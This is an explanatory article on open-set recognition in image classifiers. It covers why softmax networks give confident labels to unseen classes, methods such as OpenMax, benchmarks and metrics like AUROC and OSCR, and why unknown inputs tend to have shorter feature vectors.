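# Open-set recognition with closed-set classifiers: how feature norms and class separation reveal unseen classes

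## The task and the parts of an ordinary classifier

Open-set recognition is a machine learning problem that researchers study mostly with images. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, but in use it also receives inputs from classes that are not on the list. It must label the inputs from the listed classes correctly and reject all the others as unknown. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalized the problem in 2013.

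*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A diagnostic tool has learned to recognise five skin conditions, and a patient arrives with a sixth. The tool can only return one of its five labels, so its diagnosis is wrong. An open-set version would still tell the five conditions apart but mark the sixth as unknown, so a doctor could take over.

A closed-set classifier can answer only with the known classes, those for which it had training examples. Ordinary tests don't reveal this limitation, because every test image also comes from a known class. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, divide the classes into two sets with no overlap, the known classes C and the unknown classes U. Closed-set test images all come from C, while open-set test images come from C or U. An open-set system therefore has to return, for each image, a probability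 for every known class and a score for whether the image belongs to any known class at all. It does not have to tell one unknown class from another.

What counts as a new class depends on what distinguishes the known classes. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned two classes, one from Labradors and one from British Shorthair cats, and then receives a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds, but belongs to a known class if they are dogs and cats. It is impossible to tell from the two training classes alone which reading is right, and this ambiguity is one criticism of the older benchmarks discussed below.

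### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a related field, is the task of detecting whether an input differs from the training data in any way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) separates two kinds of difference: semantic shift, where the classes change, and covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier for dogs and cats. A fox is a semantic shift, and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift if the training photographs showed dogs on grass.

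Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs x, but not P(y|x), the distribution of labels y given the input. Semantic shift changes P(y|x). Wang and colleagues use a strict definition of semantic shift, in which P(x) stays fixed. Tamang and colleagues let P(x) change too, which is closer to practice, since a photograph of a fox is not a typical photograph of a dog or a cat.

Open-set recognition deals with semantic shift. An ideal open-set classifier would reject the fox and label the dog in the raincoat "dog", whereas an OOD detector might reasonably flag both. As *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out, the two fields also test their methods differently. OOD researchers usually take unfamiliar images from a separate, often unrelated dataset and measure only how well a method separates them from familiar ones. Open-set researchers usually split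 the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, and also measure how well the system classifies the known ones. The two fields overlap, because "near-OOD" tests use images from similar but unseen classes and so are essentially open-set recognition. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists these beside "far-OOD" tests, such as giving handwritten digits to a classifier of natural photographs.

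### From an image to a label

An ordinary image classifier has two parts, a backbone and a much smaller linear layer. The backbone turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the feature vector, f. In the small network that is standard in open-set work, f has 128 entries; in ResNet-50, a common larger network, it has 2,048. The linear layer holds one class weight vector, w, for each known class, with as many entries as f.

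The network multiplies f by each weight vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the logit, the raw score of that class:

logit of class c = w_c · f

Many networks add a constant, the bias, to each logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all known classes, so that the probabilities add up to one:

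probability of class c = e^(logit of c) / (sum of e^(logit of k) over all known classes k)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Since the sum covers only known classes, no probability is left for "none of these".

Without a bias, the logit has a second form, which van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, also give:

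logit of class c = |w_c| |f| cos(angle between w_c and f)

Here |w_c| is the length of the weight vector and |f| is the length of the feature vector, called the feature norm. The formula separates the feature vector's length from its direction. The length is the same for every class, so only the cosines, which depend on the direction, and the weight lengths |w_c| can vary between classes.

A small example shows how the length and direction of a feature vector affect the prediction. The feature vector f = (3, 4) has length 5, and three known classes have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each of length 1. The cosines between f and the weight vectors are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, so the logits are 3, 4 and −3. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.27, 0.73 and less than 0.001, and the label is class 2. Halving the feature vector to (1.5, 2) leaves its direction and the cosines unchanged,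 but the logits fall to 1.5, 2 and −1.5 and the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02. The label is still class 2, with less confidence. Turning the original vector to (4, 3) keeps its length at 5 but changes the label to class 1.

In a layer without bias, then, the feature norm can never change the predicted label. It only stretches or shrinks the gaps between the logits. If the norm carries information about whether an input belongs to a known class at all, a closed-set classifier makes no use of it when choosing a label. Many open-set methods can be sorted by whether they use the length, the direction or both. (With a bias the split is no longer exact, which is one reason why Vaze and colleagues removed the bias when they studied how features develop during training.)

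### Scores, thresholds and metrics

The simplest way to turn a closed-set classifier into an open-set one is to leave the network unchanged and compute one more number for each input, the open-set score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns the usual label. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the largest class probability as the score, and the maximum logit score (MLS) uses the largest logit. In the example above, halving the feature vector lowers the MSP from 0.73 to 0.61 and the MLS from 4 to 2, so an MLS threshold of 3 would accept the original vector and reject the halved one. These scores are used only to decide whether to reject an input, and van den Bergh and colleagues note that most of them leave the predicted label, and therefore the accuracy on known classes, unchanged.

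A stricter threshold rejects more unknown inputs but also more known ones. For example, a test might have 20 known inputs and 10 unknown ones. Of the known inputs, eight score 10, six score 8, three score 6, two score 4 and one scores 2. The classifier labels 17 of them correctly and mislabels one that scores 6, one that scores 4 and the one that scores 2. Of the unknown inputs, one scores 7, two score 5, three score 3 and four score 1.

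| Threshold | Known inputs accepted | Known inputs accepted and correctly labelled | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 6 | 85% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Researchers summarise such a table in several ways. One is the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. Here the threshold is 4 and the rate is 30%. A lower rate is better.

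The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs, and the known input scores higher in 185 of them, so the AUROC is 92.5%. An uninformative score would give an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC does not measure whether known inputs are assigned to the right class, so a classifier that confused all its known classes with one another could still reach 100%.

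The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Akshay Dhamija, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult proposed in 2018, closes that gap. At each threshold, it pairs the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, with the false-positive rate, the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts. The last two columns of the table show these rates. Plotting one against the other gives the OSCR curve, and papers usually report the area under it, also called OSCR. In the example the area is 82.5%, because in 165 of the 200 pairs of a known and an unknown input, the known input scores higher and is labeled correctly. OSCR can therefore never exceed the closed-set accuracy, 85% here, and a rise in OSCR may come from better classification, better rejection or both.

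There is some disagreement about which metric should carry the most weight. Vaze and colleagues lead with AUROC. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, use OSCR as their primary metric, arguing that separating known from unknown inputs without regard to labels belongs more to OOD detection. The area under the OSCR curve also has a technical weakness. According to *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), some methods produce many probabilities that equal 1 to any reasonable precision, a limit that logits don't have. No threshold can then bring the false-positive rate down to a low value, so the curve stops short of the left edge of the plot, and the areas for two methods may cover different ranges of false-positive rates.

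A deployed system also needs a threshold, and neither area provides one. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) therefore compares methods by their correct classification rate at a chosen false-positive rate, the share of unseen disease cases that a method mistakes for familiar ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues also report operational open-set accuracy, which sets the threshold on a validation set containing stand-ins for the unknown classes. Bahavan and colleagues decline to use this metric because the stand-ins often come from a different dataset and may be of little help in locating the boundary with the real unknown classes. Their objection seems fair, but it applies to anyone who has to set a threshold before the unknown classes appear.

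### The benchmarks

The older benchmarks reuse small image collections. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object and animal; researchers train on six and hold back the other four as unknown. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown inputs come from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100, a related collection. TinyImageNet, the hardest of the group, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Researchers normally average results over five splits into known and unknown classes.

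Vaze and colleagues object that these tests are small and don't clearly define a class. In CIFAR+10, a classifier may learn to recognize airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and then have to reject images of a bicycle, a bee, a porcupine and a baby. Those images differ from the training images in so many ways that a high score may reflect colour or texture more than how well the classifier has learned the classes.

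Their alternative, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), uses three image collections, whose classes are bird species, car models and aircraft variants respectively, and a large test on ImageNet, a general photograph collection. It also grades the unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy unknown | Medium unknown | Hard unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
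| Birds (CUB) | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

For the bird images, Vaze and colleagues define the difficulty of an unknown species as its similarity to the closest known species. The images have labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The frequencies of these attributes in a species form a vector, and the similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Vaze and colleagues drew a million random choices of known species and kept the one that produced the hardest unknown sets.

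Vaze and colleagues grade the difficulty of unknown aircraft classes by manufacturer, family and variant. An easy unknown aircraft shares no manufacturer with any known class. A medium one shares a manufacturer but not a family, and a hard one is a different variant in a known family, as the Airbus A330-300 is to the A330-200. They grade car classes by name. Easy unknown cars share only the make with a known class, while hard ones share the make and model but differ in body type or year. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that the car grading is the least reliable, because cars with similar names may not look alike.

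ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. Candidate unknown classes are sorted into easy and hard sets by the sum of their distances to all 1,000 known classes. This measure is coarser than the one for birds, because an unknown class that is very similar to one known class can still have a large total if it is far from the other 999. When reporting results on birds and aircraft, researchers usually merge the medium and hard sets into one "hard" set.

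Classifiers for such specialised collections normally start from a network trained on ImageNet. That would leak information here, because ImageNet contains some of the classes that are meant to be unknown. Vaze and colleagues instead start from a network trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes.

Before SSB, the usual measure of difficulty was openness, which goes back to Scheirer and colleagues and depends only on the number of classes. In a common form, with K known classes and M classes in the test altogether,

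openness = 1 − √(2K / (K + M))

Openness is zero when no unknown classes appear and rises towards one as their number grows. CIFAR-10, split into six known and four unknown classes, has an openness of about 13%, CIFAR+10 about 33%, TinyImageNet 57% and CIFAR+50 63%.

The easy and hard tests in the ImageNet part of SSB each have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so both have an openness of 18%. Yet AUROC was five to six points lower on the hard test for both methods that Vaze and colleagues tried. They then drew unknown classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000. This raised the openness from 18% to 59%, but performance fell by only about 0.6 points. At least on ImageNet, the difficulty of an open-set problem depends far more on which classes are unknown than on how many there are.

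## Why unknown inputs get confident known labels

A closed-set classifier has to assign every unknown input to a known class, and it often gives that class much of the probability. If it spread the probability evenly over the known classes instead, a threshold on the MSP would catch every unknown input. The confidence comes partly from the softmax function, partly from the way the last layer divides up feature space, and partly from the features that unknown and known classes share.

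### No probability for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so with K known classes the largest probability can never fall below 1/K. That minimum is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for 1,000. A network with 1,000 classes could therefore give an unknown input a low probability for every class, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) notes that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce such low probabilities.

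Even when the probabilities are spread out, they are hard to interpret. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) both give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, although the second set is all strongly negative. The logits (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, −10) both give the first two classes about 50% each, although the first input may match two known classes well and the second may match none.

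Bendale and Boult describe thresholding softmax probabilities as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) makes the same distinction for older classifiers with a "reject option". These abstain when an input falls between two known classes, which is different from an input belonging to neither.

### Class regions without training data

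The problem is older than deep networks. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, starts from the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Everything on one side of the boundary gets the same label, however far away it is. In the paper's example, the class of interest is "dog" and the other known classes are frogs and birds. The classifier labels a raccoon "dog", and it does the same for a point far from every training image. Mahdavi and Carvalho add that such a classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so the remote point gets a very confident label.

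Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from any known data open space, and propose a measure of how much of it a classifier claims for a known class. They draw a large ball around the training data and define

open-space risk = (volume of open space labelled as the class) / (total volume labelled as the class)

where both volumes lie inside the ball. For a flat boundary, the risk depends only on the size of the ball. If the training data fill a ball of radius r, the larger ball has radius R and the space has d dimensions, then

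open-space risk ≈ 1 − (r/R)^d

which approaches one as R grows. In two dimensions, a ball ten times as wide as the data gives a risk of 99%. In 128 dimensions, a ball only 10% wider than the data already gives 99.9995%, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

Scheirer and colleagues then define open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of open-space risk and the ordinary error on the training data. Each is easy to minimise alone, since a system that rejects every input has no open-space risk and a closed-set classifier can fit the training data. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, confining the class to the slab between them. As the ball grows, the slab's share of its volume shrinks to zero. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) gives the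 multi-class version, which sums both risks over the classes.

The definition doesn't specify what distance counts as "far" or in which space to measure it. Bendale and Boult argue for measuring it in a layer inside the network. Pixel distance is a poor guide because a small change to the pixels can change the label completely.

The last layer of a deep network has the same weakness as the support vector machine. The boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, is flat. Take three classes with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and no bias. Their regions are three wedges that meet at the origin and cover the whole plane. The feature vector (5, −50) is about 84 degrees from the weight vector of class 1, almost a right angle. Its logits are 5, −50 and −5, so softmax gives class 1 a probability of 99.995%. Class 1 gets this probability because it matches the input better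 than the other two classes do, even though the match is poor.

### What scaling does to softmax

The feature vector (5, −50) also shows the effect of length. The ratio between two classes' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. Multiplying all the logits by a factor multiplies every difference by the same factor, so the ratios change exponentially with it.

| Logits | Largest probability |
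|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.99 |

In a layer without bias, the step from the second row to the last corresponds to making the feature vector five times as long.

Van den Bergh and colleagues work out how long a feature vector has to be to guarantee a given confidence. With K classes, the probability of class c exceeds 1 − ε if

|f| > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)] / [|w_c| cos(angle between w_c and f) − the largest such product among the other classes]

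Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1, and the cosines between them and the feature vector are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6. The denominator is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For a confidence of 99%, ε is 0.01 and the numerator is log 99 + log 2, or about 5.3. Any feature vector with these cosines and a length above about 26.4 gets a probability above 99%, although its direction is only moderately closer to the best class than to the second best. A feature vector of length 5 in the same direction gets 73%.

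The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It explains why training with cross-entropy favours long feature vectors, since this standard loss function falls as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Unknown inputs often have shorter feature vectors, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, moving an input far enough from the origin will almost always make the gaps between logits arbitrarily large.

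The family consists of networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The networks may have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and may use average or maximum pooling. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within one region, each ReLU unit is either on or off throughout, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula:

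logits = V x + a

Here x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. V and a differ from region to region.

The proof scales an input x by a growing factor α, so the points αx form a straight ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From there on, the logits are α(Vx) + a. Since a is fixed, the class with the largest entry in Vx has a logit that exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its probability approaches one.

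For example, suppose Vx = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and a = (0, 1, 0), and the ray is in its final region by α = 1. The logits there are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.1, and class 2 leads with a probability of about 60%. At α = 10, classes 1 and 2 tie. At α = 100, the logits are 30, 21 and −10, and class 1 has a probability of 99.99%.

The theorem requires that no region have two identical rows in V, because otherwise the logits of those two classes would stay a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues consider this requirement very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" inputs, which excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly.

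Thresholds on the softmax output can't catch these inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, can't either, because the gaps between logits still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from the data, these outputs all approach zero, and the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes.

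The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much scaling is needed. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the valid range, but when the researchers clipped them back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

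They also tried to reduce this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training. For each noise image, they searched its neighbourhood for the variation with the highest confidence and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that variation. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence with and without this training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
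|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The remedy worked on noise, where confidence fell to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, and it helped considerably on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other everyday objects and animals, the AUROC stayed at about 85%. The theorem applies to inputs far from the training data, but the unknown classes in open-set recognition are often close to it.

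### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

An unknown class usually shares some features with a known one. A network that has learned to recognise dogs by features such as fur, four legs and pointed ears will respond to the same features in a wolf, so the dog logit is high. According to the familiarity hypothesis, networks detect unknown inputs mainly by the absence of familiar features, and a wolf lacks few of them.

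The wolf also has features that dogs lack, but these may not lower its dog logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, attribute this to the last layer, where each class's weight vector has many entries close to zero. These small weights keep features that matter for other classes from disturbing the logit. Suppose a class has the weight vector (1, 1, 0). A known input with features (4, 4, 0) and an unknown input with features (4, 4, 6) both get a logit of 8, because the third feature, the only one that differs, is multiplied by zero.

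Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a large modern network, comparing 40 images of one ImageNet class with the unknown images that the network assigned to that class most confidently. The feature vectors of the two groups looked clearly different, but the average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones. A score that also compares the features with the class average, before and after multiplication by the weights, separated the groups better, at 0.65 against 0.37. Because the example covers one class and uses unknown images picked for their high confidence, it shows how the effect can arise but not how common it is.

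In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied overconfidence from overlapping classes in three datasets of network traffic from industrial control systems, with half of the classes held back as unknown. OVRN-CD, an earlier open-set method, rejected 99.87% of the unknown samples in the SCADA dataset but only 16.39% in the GAS dataset.

Zhao and colleagues' method adds random noise to a trained network's weights several times and measures how much the average output changes. In their tests, the output tended to change more for known inputs than for unknown ones. Used alone, this signal gave an accuracy, counting both correct labels and correct rejections, of 99.65% on the ELECTRA dataset, but only 72.96% on GAS and 71.96% on SCADA. They attribute the lower accuracy to unknown classes that overlap with known ones, because small disturbances then affect both in similar ways.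 Adding two classifiers to separate known from unknown samples raised accuracy on GAS to 95.27%.

That gain depends on information that an ordinary closed-set classifier doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues chose their settings on a validation set that contained a fifth of the unknown samples, and they trained the added classifiers on test samples that the noise signal had flagged as unknown. The result suggests that overlapping classes can be told apart once some unknown examples are available, but it is weaker evidence of what is possible with known classes alone. The three collections also differ in more than their degree of overlap, so we can't be certain that overlap caused the drop from ELECTRA to GAS.

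### OpenMax, the first repair for deep networks

Bendale and Boult proposed OpenMax to replace the softmax step in an already trained network. It relies on the idea that an image of a known class produces a typical pattern across all the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for "hammerhead", other sharks and whales, but not the logit for "baseball". An unknown input may produce a high "hammerhead" logit without the rest of the pattern.

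Before use, OpenMax needs some statistics from the training images:

1. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of all correctly classified training images. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. It measures the distance from each of these images to the mean.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 per class in the original experiments.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that if the distribution of the maximum of many independent samples settles into a stable shape, it must belong to one of three families, including the Weibull. The fitted curve converts a new input's distance into the probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

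OpenMax takes the classes with the highest logits, ten in the original experiments, and lowers each logit in proportion to the input's outlier probability for that class. The reduction is strongest for the top class and weaker for each lower-ranked class. OpenMax assigns the total amount removed to a new "unknown" class, then applies softmax to the known classes and the new one together. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

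Suppose an input has logits (10, 5, 0), which softmax turns into 99.3% for class 1. OpenMax revises all three logits, with rank factors of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the input is far from the mean of class 1, with an outlier probability of 90%, the logit of class 1 falls by 10 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 6, to 4. With the same outlier probability for class 2, its logit falls by 1.5, to 3.5. The unknown class receives the total removed, 7.5, as its logit, giving it a probability of about 95%. If instead (10, 5, 0) is typical of class 1, and its outlier probability is only 5%, class 1 keeps a logit of about 9.7 and a probability above 99%.

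OpenMax adds the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. Bendale and Boult also prove that it bounds open-space risk, because the probability of a known class falls as the input moves away from the class mean. With softmax, moving further in the direction of the leading class only increases that class's probability.

The main OpenMax experiment used AlexNet, an early deep network, with 50,000 images from its 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images. Fooling images are artificial patterns that people can't recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. It did particularly well on the fooling images, whose makers had raised one logit without adjusting the related ones.

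OpenMax did little against unknown classes that closely resemble a known one. Bendale and Boult say it will probably not reject fine-grained variants of a known class, such as another kind of shark, because their logit patterns are nearly the same as the known class's. It therefore addresses the first two causes of confident errors much better than it addresses overlap between classes.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to OpenMax. Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, write that OpenMax and a related method were not much better than a good closed-set classifier. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared OpenMax with simple scores on networks trained only on known classes. Their ImageNet tests, P1 to P3, use unknown classes increasingly similar to the known ones. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

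| Test | MSP | OpenMax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 93.7 | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| ImageNet P1 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet P2 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet P3 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.7 |

OpenMax beat the MSP on four of the five tests, but not on P3, where the classes are most alike. The maximum logit, which needs no fitting, did better on every test except P1. OpenMax also changed the predicted labels of some known inputs, which lowered its closed-set accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the ImageNet tests.

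Unlike the original, the version in this comparison works on feature vectors instead of logits and measures distance only by angle. Bendale and Boult had warned that an angular distance may fail to limit open space, because a point can lie in the same direction as a known class and still be very far from it. The change may partly explain the weaker results, although the choice of distance made little difference in the original experiments.

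Results from other fields are mixed. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), OpenMax had a slightly lower AUROC than the MSP on African wildlife images (92.5% against 93.1%) and a slightly higher one on Swedish images (91.6% against 91.2%). OpenMax looked stronger in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which studied an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases by smell. It closed much of the gap between softmax and the best methods, but the study held out only five pathogens, too few to establish a ranking.

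OpenMax's performance also depends heavily on settings such as the number of extreme distances used in the fit, according to *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), a paper on recognising radio transmitters by their signals. In the tests by van den Bergh and colleagues, the best number was 750 on P1 and P2, 100 on P3 and anywhere from 10 to 500 on the CIFAR tests. They found these values by searching on validation data, and Bendale and Boult likewise used a sample of open-set images to choose theirs, so a user without such a sample has to guess.

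## Why unknown inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors

In many trained classifiers, inputs from unknown classes have shorter feature vectors than inputs from known classes, as Dhamija, Günther and Boult reported in 2018. This pattern also has uses outside open-set recognition. According to *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023), face recognition systems use the feature norm to reject strangers and rate photo quality, and person-search systems use it to distinguish people from the background.

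Researchers disagree about the cause. The usual explanation starts with what the training loss does to the length of a feature vector.

### How the training loss acts on length

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. To isolate its effect on length, fix the direction of a feature vector and let only its length r change. In a layer without bias, the logit of class k is then r × u_k, where u_k is the logit of that class at length one. If y is the correct class, the loss is

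L = −r u_y + log(sum over k of e^(r u_k))

and its slope with respect to the length is

dL/dr = (sum over k of p_k u_k) − u_y

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. The sum is an average of the u values, weighted by the current probabilities. Since training lowers the loss, it lengthens the vector if u_y is above this average and shortens it if u_y is below.

Suppose u = (1, 0.5, −1) and r = 1. The probabilities are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the weighted average is 0.67. If class 1 is correct, the slope is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 and the vector grows. If class 2 is correct, the slope is 0.67 − 0.5 = +0.17 and the vector shrinks. The slope changes with the length:

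| Correct class | Slope at r = 0 | Slope at r = 1 | Slope at r = 5 | Length with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | −0.33 | −0.04 | No limit |
| 2 | −0.33 | +0.17 | +0.46 | 0.55 |
| 3 | +1.17 | +1.67 | +1.96 | 0 |

The slope of the loss can only rise as r increases, because its rate of change is the variance of the u values under the current probabilities, and a variance is never negative. If the correct class has the highest logit, a longer vector therefore always lowers the loss, though by less and less. If u_y is below the plain average of all the u values (0.17 here), the best length is zero, where softmax gives every class the same probability. If u_y is between the average and the highest u value, the best length is finite and above zero.

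The same formula applies to ambiguous images. Suppose the network gives the direction above to many training images, some from class 1 and others from class 2. If 90% belong to class 1, the length that minimises their average loss is about 4.4. If only half do, it is about 1.3. The best vector is therefore shorter when its direction indicates the class less reliably.

This is a simplification. A real network can't set the length of each vector separately, because all images share the same weights. Training also changes the vectors' directions, so a misclassified image's vector may still become long once it points towards the right class.

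### Feature norms during training

To measure how feature norms develop, Vaze and colleagues trained the standard small network on the usual CIFAR-10 split of six known and four unknown classes. After each stage of training, they averaged the feature norms of the test images, separately for known and unknown classes. They ran the experiment once with the usual 128-dimensional features and once with two-dimensional features, which they could plot.

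At the start of training, known and unknown images had feature vectors of similar length. In both versions, the feature norms then grew much more for the known classes than for the unknown classes. The class weight vectors also grew, as the formula suggests, since a longer weight vector scales up the logits in the same way as a longer feature vector.

Vaze and colleagues attribute the gap to hard training images, which the network classifies wrongly or with little confidence. To lower the loss on such an image, training has to reduce the logits of the wrong classes. With six classes and only two dimensions, the weight vectors point all around the origin, so turning the feature vector away from one wrong class usually turns it towards another. Shortening the feature vector is then the only way to reduce all the wrong logits. Vaze and colleagues report the same tendency in 128 dimensions, even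 though the feature vector has room there to turn away from every wrong class at once. They also cite an earlier observation from face verification that networks place hard images closer to the origin.

The norms in this experiment grew despite weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero. Vaze and colleagues used a strength of 0.0001 and also varied it to see how the norms responded. Park and colleagues object that the argument doesn't hold in general. In their experiment with weight decay, feature vectors got shorter overall during training, yet the gap in length between familiar and unfamiliar images remained obvious. The gap therefore can't depend on the vectors of familiar images getting longer in absolute terms.

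A weaker form of the argument avoids this objection. Weight decay shortens all feature vectors, while the loss counteracts this only for the training images and inputs that resemble them. Known inputs would then have longer feature vectors than unknown ones even if every vector shrank.

### From hard training images to unknown classes

The derivation applies only to training images. Unknown inputs never enter the loss, so training has no direct effect on the length of their feature vectors. Vaze and colleagues conclude that these vectors will be short by assuming that a network treats an image from a new class like a hard training image. There are reasons to doubt that this extrapolation always holds.

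A classifier can be confident about an unknown input, such as a wolf with a high dog logit. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this confident confusion between similar classes the "familiarity trap". These inputs resemble easy training examples, so their feature vectors may be long.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses the feature norm to detect unfamiliar inputs. However, a 2022 version of the paper warns that a network's filters can also respond strongly to images unlike any it has seen, including unrecognisable patterns and adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network.

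Some evidence supports the idea that inputs resembling training images get feature vectors of similar length. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested methods that add stand-ins for unknown classes to the training data. On the ImageNet test P3 and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, two of these methods pulled feature norms towards zero, an effect they call magnitude collapse. The known classes 1 and 9 in EMNIST look very much like some of the stand-ins. After ordinary training, the system accepted and correctly labelled 94% to 98% of class 1 inputs. After training with the two collapsing methods, the lowest figures were 66% and 58%. Shortening the stand-ins' vectors therefore seems to have also harmed a known class that looks like them. However, class 9 did slightly better than under ordinary training, so resemblance alone doesn't determine the effect.

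### Inputs that training moves less

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that applies directly to unknown inputs. Huang and colleagues found that most common architectures, when their weights are still random, map all inputs to nearly the same point in feature space. Training moves the features of the training images away from this point. The features of other inputs move farther the more those inputs resemble the training images.

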